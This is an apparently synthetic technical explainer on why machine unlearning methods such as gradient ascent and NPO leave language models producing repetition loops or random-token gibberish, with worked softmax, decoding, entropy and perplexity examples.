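# Repetition Loops and Random-Token Gibberish in Unlearned Language Models

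## Unlearning and the two ways it breaks a model's text

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and it memorises parts of that collection. Some of what it memorises causes trouble later. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists social security numbers, text from the Harry Potter novels and practical help with biological weapons as examples. It also cites privacy laws in the European Union and California that let people demand the deletion of their data.

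The cleanest way to make a model unlearn material is to remove it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Editing the trained model directly is also hard, because its knowledge is spread across entangled parameters, with no identifiable unit for each fact (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*). Most unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further to push it away from the unwanted material. None of the methods that Shankar and colleagues review produces a model strictly equivalent to a retrained one.

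The extra training often does harm well beyond its target. A damaged model may answer a question with one word repeated a hundred times, or with a string of unrelated words.

### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning uses a forget set, which holds the material the model should lose, and a retain set of examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) defines the goal as updating the model's parameters to remove the targeted information while preserving behaviour on the retain set.

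Much of the evidence on broken text comes from TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, with twenty pairs per author, all written by GPT-4. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove two, ten or twenty of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and it takes little compute to train a comparison model without the removed authors. TOFU's retain set closely resembles its forget set, since it consists of more invented authors in the same style. In other experiments, the two sets differ more. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used biosecurity text as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which presumably protects harmless biology less directly.

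*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that a TOFU comparison model makes up answers to questions about authors it never saw. When asked about one invented author, whose parents were a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, it said they were a makeup artist and a research scientist. GPT-4o judged 74% of the model's answers to forget-set questions to be hallucinations of this sort. Unlearning tries to imitate this model, which answers these questions fluently but wrongly. Whether that is a good goal is disputed, but a model that produces loops or random words has not met it.

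### From logits to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Llama 2, the model in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Given the text so far, call it *s*, the model's layers compute an internal vector, and a final component turns that vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

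$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution.

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the first logit alone to −2 changes the probabilities to about 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26. The second token's probability nearly triples even though its logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities must sum to one. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts its account of unlearning from this constraint, which means that lowering the probability of one response has to raise the probability of others.

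A decoding rule then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution, repeating this process until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) describes the token a reader sees as merely a sample from the distribution. The output text is therefore indirect evidence about the probabilities behind it.

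### Four unlearning objectives

An unlearning objective is the quantity that the extra training drives up or down. Four of them matter most for broken text.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set, which makes the answers in that set less and less probable. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set, and a weight sets the balance between the two.

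Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), a form of gradient ascent whose updates on an example weaken as that example becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Researchers usually combine NPO with training on the retain set as well.

Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes a middle layer's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those on retain-set text close to their original values. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU, which works on hidden activations, with NPO, which works on output probabilities.

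None of the four objectives specifies what the model should write in place of the forgotten answer. Fan and colleagues call such methods untargeted, to distinguish them from methods that train the model to refuse with a reply such as "I don't know". A page of nonsense can satisfy an untargeted objective as well as a fluent wrong answer can. Only the retain set, if the method uses one, trains the model towards readable text.

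### Loops, random tokens and broken grammar

A repetition loop is output that repeats a token or short phrase until the length limit cuts it off. Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a small Llama 3.2 model to remove 10% of TOFU, then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. The original model had answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. The unlearned one answered:

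> always always always always always always always always

and carried on like that for hundreds of words. The repeated unit need not be a word. Among the samples in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, are a dollar sign and question mark in alternation, a run of line breaks, and the word "at" 128 times over, 128 tokens being the length limit in that experiment. A loop can also start late. Yuan and colleagues show a model, unlearned with gradient ascent and retain-set training, that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then falls into "work work work".

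Random-token gibberish is output made of varied tokens with no grammatical or logical connection. An invented example shows the pure form:

> lantern )) Tuesday oblig 47 beneath vinegar http recount seldom

Real samples this clean are hard to find in the papers on unlearning. The nearest one in Xu and colleagues comes from a model unlearned with a variant of NPO. The prompt was the start of a sentence giving a man's address, and the model continued:

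> at 7 at 712 at Globus Stromberg at 71017 at Stockholm.

Even this output is a poor example of random-token gibberish. Five of its eleven words are "at", which the same model repeats endlessly in other outputs. Stockholm is the correct city, and the sevens may be left over from the memorised house number, 77. The output is partly a repetition loop and partly a leak of memorised information, with perhaps two or three random words.

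Broken grammar falls between these failures and normal text, and is best understood as partial damage. The frame of a sentence survives, but some of its parts are missing, misplaced or replaced by intruding tokens. Xu and colleagues give two samples from a model they had unlearned with gradient ascent and retain-set training. On a forget-set question, it wrote "at" over and over. On a retain-set question about an author's award nominations, it began "Besides the at at the Venice Lux at at the 2018". The opening word and the Italian setting fit the question, but the intruding token is the same "at" that the model repeated on the forget-set question. In this model, at least, broken grammar looks like a milder form of the damage that produces loops, though two samples cannot show that this holds generally.

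Partial damage may also tend towards randomness. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a reasoning model that had not undergone unlearning. It describes brief episodes in which seemingly random tokens, such as a stray Tibetan token, interrupt otherwise coherent reasoning. It uses "gibberish" only for these episodes and treats repetition as a different kind of degeneration.

Few papers on unlearning distinguish carefully between repetition loops and random-token gibberish. Zhang and colleagues report that gradient ascent often yields "gibberish", but later describe its output as repeated words or gibberish sentences with unreasonably low diversity. Low diversity indicates a loop, whereas "gibberish" suggests varied, random tokens. Li and colleagues introduce their "always always" sample as "random listings of words". Fan and colleagues apply "nonsensical" both to an NPO model's "@nate@nate@nate"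 and to an RMU model's "it is not the way it is added by someone". The NPO output is a loop. The RMU output is nearly grammatical but unrelated to the question, which was about viruses, so it is better classed as partial damage than as random tokens.

Human ratings can also hide the difference. In the user study in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), participants marked each answer yes or no for gibberish, a category that covered nonsense, random words and incoherence. A loop and a random string would both get a yes, so a high gibberish rate shows that the text is unreadable but not which failure made it so. The only safe way to decide whether a paper is evidence for either failure is to read its printed samples.

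Models can also loop without unlearning, so a loop alone does not prove that unlearning caused damage. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, responded to a prompt of scrambled characters by repeating one Korean syllable for thousands of tokens and then a lion emoji until it reached the length limit. Attributing a loop to unlearning requires the original model's answer to the same prompt, which Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both print.

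### Entropy and perplexity

Three quantities put numbers on these failures. They measure different objects, and two of them share the name "entropy".

Distribution entropy describes the model's probabilities at one position, before it has chosen a token:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid s)\,\log_2 p(v \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and highest if every token is equally likely. The toy distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has an entropy of 1.20 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 bits for three tokens. A uniform distribution over Llama 2's vocabulary has an entropy of $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits.

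Token entropy describes a finished text. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced it as a measure for unlearned models, take the relative frequency $r_k$ of each of the *m* different tokens in an output of *N* tokens, compute the entropy of those frequencies, and divide by the largest value it could have:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{1}{\log_2 N}\,\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k \log_2 \frac{1}{r_k}$$

For an output of 128 tokens the divisor is $\log_2 128 = 7$, which makes small cases easy to work out.

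| Output of 128 tokens | Entropy of the frequencies | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One token, 128 times | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two tokens in alternation | 1 bit | 1/7, about 0.14 |
| 16 different tokens, then another token 112 times | 1.04 bits | about 0.15 |
| A phrase of 16 different tokens, 8 times | 4 bits | 4/7, about 0.57 |
| 128 different tokens | 7 bits | 1 |

The third row represents a good short answer that runs into a loop, like the one about the Eiffel Tower, and it scores almost the same as two alternating symbols. The fourth row is also a loop, but a long repeated phrase can score fairly high because the formula ignores token order. The measure cannot distinguish gibberish from prose at the top of the scale, since a fluent ten-word sentence with no repeated token and a list of ten unrelated words both score 1. A value near zero is therefore strong evidence of a loop, but a high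 value shows only that the tokens vary.

Perplexity brings in a scoring model, which may or may not be the model that wrote the text. If the scoring model gives each token $y_t$ the probability $q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ in view of the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of *T* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a scoring model assigns to a text's tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, by this average, as predictable as a choice among four equally likely options. A scoring model with a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens gives every token a probability of 1/32,000, so any text has a perplexity of 32,000. Perplexity can exceed 32,000 when a model puts most of its probability on other tokens and gives the actual ones far less than 1/32,000 each.

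The choice of text matters as much as the choice of scorer. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks fluency on fixed texts by dividing the unlearned model's perplexity by the original model's. A ratio near one on retain-set text indicates that fluency has survived, and a rise on forget-set text is compatible with successful unlearning. Gradient ascent is designed to produce that rise, since it increases the average prediction loss per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. These ratios don't measure the quality of the text the model generates, which can be a repetition loop that the model itself scores at very low perplexity even when its perplexity on the forgotten answer is very high.

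Perplexity on a model's own output is a misleading measure of broken text because it can be low for a loop and high for a readable answer. Loops get low values, which are usually taken as a sign of fluency, because each next word is easy to predict. If a model gives the first "at" a probability of only one in ten thousand and each of the following 127 a probability of 0.99, the perplexity of the whole is about 1.09, close to the minimum of 1, because the unlikely first step barely affects the average. Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.22 for an "at" loop and 7.43 for the original model's fluent answer to the same question, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.13. Their own method's answer, which was vague but readable, scored 46.74.

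A high average perplexity can mislead because perplexity has no upper limit, so a few extreme outputs can dominate the average. If 199 answers have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 20 billion, the mean is about 100 million, even though a reader would notice nothing wrong with 199 of the 200 answers. A few extreme answers may explain the averages above 100 million that Xu and colleagues report for NPO models whose retain-set answers GPT-4o rated 3.8 out of 5 for fluency. They report only the averages, so the spread is a guess.

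## How decoding turns a damaged distribution into a loop or into random words

The same next-token distribution can produce a repetition loop under one decoding rule and random-token gibberish under another. The kind of broken text therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule.

### Peaked and flat distributions

A peaked distribution puts most of its probability on one token or a few, and a flat one spreads it over many. Healthy models produce both. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found both in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its distributions were flat where dozens or hundreds of nouns or verbs could reasonably come next, and peaked where the context nearly settled the next word.

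A healthy model's text progresses because the most likely next token changes as the context grows. If damage removes this dependence on context, the model computes the same distribution at every position. The output then depends only on the shape of that distribution and on the decoding rule.

| Same distribution at every position | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked, with the top token at 0.99 | The top token, endlessly | Long runs of the top token, with an occasional stray |
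| Flat, with the top token at 0.03 | The top token, endlessly | Mostly unrelated words |

Greedy decoding gives the same output in both rows because it always picks the most probable token, however low that probability is. A greedy loop can therefore come from a model that is almost certain of the next token or from one with hardly any preference, and only sampling shows which.

Complete loss of context is a simplification, because a damaged model may still respond to its context but do so wrongly, ranking a different unsuitable token highest at each position. Greedy decoding could then also produce unrelated words. Gradient ascent tends to produce peaked distributions because the probability it removes moves to tokens that were already likely. Representation misdirection can weaken the model's dependence on context by scrambling the activations that carry it.

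### A top token with probability 0.03

Suppose that "at" has probability 0.03 at every position and that the other 31,999 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary share the remaining 0.97 equally. Each of them has a probability of about 0.00003, so "at" is about a thousand times likelier than any other token but still unlikely to be sampled at any given position. The distribution's entropy is 14.7 bits, close to the maximum of 15.0.

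With the same model, greedy decoding fills a 128-token output with "at", while plain sampling produces "at" about four times among some 124 other tokens, nearly all different. Token entropy is 0 for the greedy text and about 0.99 for the sampled text. Plain sampling picks "at" with probability 0.03 at each step, so its chance of producing the greedy loop is $0.03^{128}$, or about one in $10^{195}$.

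Many experiments use a decoding rule somewhere between these two. Temperature divides every logit by a number *t* before the softmax:

$$p_t(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v/t}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/t}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it, and higher values flatten it. As the temperature *t* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Truncation discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

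Applied to the example, these rules give very different texts:

| Decoding rule | Probability of "at" under the rule | Other tokens in an output of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.97 | about 4 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.96 | about 5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.033 | about 124 |
| Plain sampling | 0.03 | about 124 |

Halving the temperature turns gibberish into something close to a loop because it squares every probability before rescaling. A token that was a thousand times as likely as another becomes a million times as likely. Top-k has a similar effect because it discards nearly all the other tokens. Top-p barely changes the text, since it must keep about 28,700 tokens to reach a total of 0.9. The example is extreme because no other token is nearly as likely as "at". If thirty tokens had a probability of about 0.03 each, only greedy decoding would produce a loop.

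A model that cannot use its context may well give one output a clearly higher probability than any other. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Its training data contain *n* equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct action. In every context, the correct action appears with probability 1 − *p*, and an easy action, the same in all contexts, appears with probability *p*. A learner that cannot tell the contexts apart fits these data best by giving the easy action probability *p* and each correct action (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy action gets 0.3 and each correct action gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy action every time, even though the correct action has probability 0.7 in every context in the training data. In ordinary text, common tokens such as commas and line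 breaks presumably take the place of the easy action.

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested something close to this on 17 undamaged models. Each model received only the last two tokens at each step and continued greedily from 96 random starts. In eight of the 17, at least 30% of the starts ended in a token that repeated forever, and one token was the endpoint for at least 30% of them. In several models of the open Pythia family, that token was the line break. Other models cycled among several tokens or wandered, so a very short context makes one-token loops common but not certain. With a window of 16 tokens, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. The experiment is only an analogy for a damaged model, because it withholds context from a healthy model, whereas a damaged model receives the context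 and fails to use it.

### Why loops sustain themselves

In a real loop, the repeated text becomes part of the context and raises the probability of more repetition, an important effect that a fixed distribution leaves out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of tokens were more likely in the second copy than in the first. The average token probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

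Xu, Liu and colleagues found the effect even in sentences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, although the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. So a nonsense phrase can, in principle, also become a loop if the model happens to repeat it. The researchers suggest that the model learns a shortcut, which is to copy whatever followed the same words earlier. Imitation of human writing is a poor explanation, since only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia text were immediate repetitions.

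Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one, can carry out this copying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B. One head records, at the position of C, that the previous token was B. At the second B, another head, known as an induction head, attends to that position and raises the logit of C. In a run of "at at at", every "at" after the first follows another "at", so each match raises the logit of "at" again. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes loops in which induction heads dominate the logits and certain neurons amplify their signal. It also describes a simpler mechanism that needs no repeated text in the prompt, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

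Recent measurements on pruned models show the same build-up. Pruning damages a model differently from unlearning, by deleting parts such as layers or attention heads to reduce the computation it needs. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fed a model the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" over and over. The probabilities of its tokens soon rose close to 1 and stayed there. In a larger test, they took 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia, used the first of each pair as a prompt and repeated the second ten times. In pruned models that they had retrained to imitate the original model, the probability of the next repeated token rose quickly to a high plateau. Retraining that put more weight on the original model's confident predictions slowed the rise.

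Identical loops can have different internal causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared natural loops, which Pythia models fell into after ordinary text, with induced loops of the same text, which followed prompts containing the sequence twice. In both, the repeated text's probability rose and the distribution's entropy fell across cycles, but the model was confident from the start in natural loops and only after about two cycles in induced ones. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds, most strongly once the context held two copies. Many other heads each contributed slightly to the natural loops, while a few drove the induced loops and others counteracted them.

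None of these experiments used an unlearned model. Self-reinforcement probably occurs in unlearned models too, if unlearning leaves the copying heads intact. If so, a distribution recorded mid-loop is weak evidence about the original damage, because repetition may have sharpened the distribution. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy in a reasoning model dropped towards zero as soon as a loop began. The "at" loop in *ReLearn* could therefore have started from a flat distribution. Its low perplexity doesn't rule this out, because a few unlikely tokens at the start would barely raise it.

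### How long a loop lasts

Let ρ be the probability that the next token continues a loop. If ρ is the same at every step, a run has a second token with probability ρ, a third with probability ρ², and so on, which gives an average length of

$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If each token continues the loop with probability ρ, a loop lasts 10 tokens on average at ρ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The chance that a loop fills a 128-token output is about one in 650,000 at 0.9, 28% at 0.99 and 88% at 0.999. When ρ is close to 1, a small change in it can therefore determine whether the output repeats briefly or loops to the end.

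The formula applies to sampling. Under greedy decoding, a loop continues for as long as its next token ranks first, whatever its probability. Self-reinforcement raises the probability of continuing the loop as it repeats, so a constant ρ overstates the chance of escape. If the chance of escape starts at one half and halves with every token, about 29% of loops never end, and the average length is infinite. The ceiling that Xu, Liu and colleagues observed limits this growth. If the ceiling is below 1, the formula holds once the probability reaches it, with the ceiling as ρ.

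Truncation changes ρ as well. Among the tokens that top-p sampling keeps, let *a* be the total probability of those that continue the loop and *e* the total of those that leave it. Lee and colleagues give the continuation probability as

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

Alternatives outside the kept set cannot end the loop, however many there are. With *p* = 0.9, a loop token that reaches a probability of 0.9 is the only one kept, so ρ is 1 and the loop cannot end until that probability falls. This probably partly explains Mahaut and Franzon's results from applying top-p sampling to prompts that had led to loops. With *p* below 0.5, nearly all the outputs still contained repetition, and sampling was much less effective when the prompt already contained several cycles.

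Repetition also depends on how likely the model is to enter a loop. Lee and colleagues showed that the chance of a text dominated by repetition is at most the chance of entering a loop times ρⁿ, where ρ is taken at its highest value in the loop and n is the number of steps the loop must last. Halving the chance of entry halves this limit. If the loop must last 100 steps, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the limit by almost two thirds, from 0.37 to 0.13 times the chance of entry.

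Whether a model enters a loop can depend on which of several plausible tokens it picks at very few positions. Lee and colleagues took looping outputs from a healthy, unpruned model, replaced two tokens at the start of the first loop with other likely candidates, and let the model continue. The share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling.

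### Loops and incoherence without unlearning

Both failures occur in models that have never undergone unlearning. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large with each of several decoding rules. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row.

| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
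|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Plain sampling came closest to human writing in its rate of repetition, but its text was often incoherent. One passage about stranded whales turned to a "white-bat and umidauda migration", which includes an animal that does not exist. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are sampled too often. Each odd token then becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

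Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, found a similar contrast in a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia text. Repeats made up 50.9% of its four-token sequences under greedy decoding, 2.8% under top-p sampling and 1.7% under top-k, compared with 1.1% in human text. In Mahaut and Franzon's tests, Pythia models using greedy decoding looped on 82% to 99% of ordinary sentence openings, and the smallest model looped most often.

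Newer models still loop, though less often on ordinary prompts. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Duan and colleagues built 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and logic puzzles, and ran commercial models from 2025 on them with default decoding. With extended thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 7.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 6.7%. Some open models still produced loops of digits at a temperature of 1.

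High temperature produces the opposite failure. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) contrasts low-temperature text that repeats "The number of schools in the United States" with this high-temperature sample:

> detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks early Symbol dissentuggest table price laced efma

This gibberish is much closer to purely random tokens than the samples in papers on unlearning, and decoding alone produced it. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), models of different sizes turned to nonsense at the same temperature, so greater size gives no protection. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found the shift towards randomness even in a basic model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context, so the shift alone is little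 evidence of how a model uses context.

Truncation makes a healthy model's text readable by removing low-probability tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is a possible continuation in real text. Their result addresses errors in ordinary models, and a threshold does not help if unlearning has made a wrong token the most probable one. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) object more generally in *Straight to the Gradient* that top-k and top-p sampling do not correct the model's faulty token probabilities. An unlearned model that produces readable text under top-p sampling may therefore still have a badly damaged distribution.

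### Fair comparisons

A difference in decoding can outweigh damage to the model. Lee and colleagues measured looping in Llama models before pruning, and again after pruning them and retraining them on a standard set of instructions. They used the same 50-token openings from Wikipedia both times.

| Model | Top-p sampling (p = 0.9) | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
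| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the loop rate under both greedy decoding and sampling. But the intact model looped more often under greedy decoding than either pruned model did under sampling, so a comparison across the two columns would make the intact model look like the damaged one. A comparison of two unlearning methods needs the same decoding rule, including the temperature and any truncation, and the same length limit, since a longer output has more chances to enter a loop.

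Comparisons of unlearning methods must also use the same prompts, because a method tested on hard or unusual prompts can look more destructive than one tested on easy prompts simply because the prompts differ. Duan and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 7.5% of a sample of graduate-level questions and on 62% of the tasks chosen to provoke loops.

The baseline should be the original model, run on the same prompts with the same decoding rule. If the original model loops on 25% of the prompts and the unlearned model on 30%, unlearning accounts for at most a small part of the looping. Running both models with greedy decoding and again with plain sampling at a temperature of 1 helps distinguish a peaked distribution from a flat one. The clearest evidence is the next-token distribution at the first position of the answer, before repetition in the output can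 sharpen it.

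## Gradient ascent and gradient difference: where the removed probability goes

Gradient ascent takes probability away from the tokens in an answer the model is being trained to forget. Plain sampling then produces a loop if one other token gains most of that probability, or unrelated words if many tokens share it.

### One ascent step on the logits

Consider one position in a forget-set answer, and call the token that comes next there the target. The prediction loss at this position is $-\log p_{\text{target}}$. Its derivative with respect to a logit is $p_{\text{target}} - 1$ for the target and $p_j$ for any other token *j*. If training could adjust each logit directly, an ordinary training step would subtract η times this derivative, where η sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent adds it instead:

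$$z_{\text{target}} \leftarrow z_{\text{target}} - \eta\,(1 - p_{\text{target}}), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j$$

Gradient ascent lowers the target token's logit, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.25 rises five times as much as that of a token with probability 0.05. Because the rises are unequal, the ratios between these tokens' probabilities widen, and the most likely alternative gains probability relative to the rest.

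Suppose the target has a probability of 0.60 and three other tokens have 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With η = 1, the first step lowers the target's logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Repeated steps give these probabilities:

| Steps | Target | Runner-up | Third token | Fourth token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.66 |
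| 2 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.42 |

Entropy rises at first because the step takes probability from the most likely token and evens out the distribution. It falls once the runner-up becomes the most likely token, and it tends to zero as the runner-up's probability approaches 1. Papers disagree about whether ascent flattens or concentrates probability, and in this example it first flattens the distribution and then concentrates it.

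Greedy decoding would change its output after the second step, when the runner-up overtakes the target. If training stopped there, the model might give a different but readable answer. The later steps add no further forgetting under greedy decoding, but they keep sharpening the distribution.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this flow of probability to already likely tokens the squeezing effect, and lists machine unlearning among the places where such negative updates occur. Ren analyzes the case where only the model's final component is trained and its input vector stays fixed. The logits then change exactly as above, except that η is multiplied by the squared length of that vector.

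For any step size, the target token loses probability because its logit is the only one that falls, and the most likely other token gains probability because its logit rises at least as much as any other.

The remaining tokens may gain or lose. For a small step, the relative change in the probability of a non-target token *j* is

$$\frac{\Delta p_j}{p_j} \approx \eta\left(p_j + p_{\text{target}} - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

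The sum includes every token, the target among them, and is large when the distribution is peaked. Token *j* gains probability only if its probability exceeds the sum minus the target's probability. At the start of the worked example, the sum is 0.435 and the target's probability is 0.60, so the difference is negative and every alternative gains. Once the target has nearly vanished and one token dominates, only the dominant token exceeds the difference, so it gains probability while all the others lose it.

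This is why squeezing gets worse when the target is already unlikely. With the same four probabilities but the 0.05 token as the target, one step with η = 1 raises the leading token from 0.60 to 0.71 and lowers the target from 0.05 to 0.01. The other two tokens fall from 0.25 to 0.21 and from 0.10 to 0.07. Less than 0.04 of the leading token's gain of almost 0.11 comes from the target, and the rest comes from the two tokens that the step was not meant to suppress.

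Ren gives an intuitive reason for this. The target's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. An update can lower that probability by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator. Raising the logit of the most likely other token enlarges the denominator fastest, because the exponential is steepest there. If all the tokens started out equally likely, the others would share the probability the target lost equally, but a pretrained model's next-token distribution is rarely that uniform.

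*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that process both images and text, when they are trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It attributes squeezing to the unregulated push against "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small, rather than to the use of preferences. Gradient ascent turns every target into something like an easy negative within a few steps.

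*SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences, claiming that lowering the probability of an improbable sequence concentrates probability on the most probable one. This claim is less secure than the token-level result because the paper treats every possible sequence as an item in one softmax, whereas a language model has no separate score for each sequence and computes a sequence's probability token by token.

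### A push that never fades

Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, because the push on the correct token is proportional to one minus its probability. Under gradient ascent the push has the same size, so it grows as the target's probability falls. In the worked example it was 0.40 at the first step and 0.98 at the fifth, when the target's probability was only 0.02. The loss, $-\log p_{\text{target}}$, has no upper limit, so ascent never finishes. Each later step in the example adds about 2 to the loss, although a reader would see no difference in the output.

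Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced this through a real run. They wrote the gradient for a token as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. They call the factor 1/*p* the inverse confidence and hold it mainly responsible for excessive unlearning, because it gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. When they used gradient ascent to remove ten of the 200 TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model, the inverse confidence passed $10^{17}$ around step 30 of about 60.

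The inverse confidence, 1/*p*, multiplies the derivative of *p* with respect to the target's own logit, which is *p*(1 − *p*). Their product is 1 − *p*, the push derived above, so the updates did not become $10^{17}$ times larger. The inverse confidence keeps the push at full strength as *p* falls, when it would otherwise shrink toward zero.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how each update affected the loss on the forget set and on other data. They took the dot product of two gradients, one for the unlearning objective and one for the loss on the data in question. A negative value means the update makes the model worse on those data. For gradient ascent, the value on the forget set dropped from about zero to −350,000, and the value on other data followed it closely. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, performance was falling faster on the forget set than on other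 data, so stopping early might have preserved much of the model's performance on other data.

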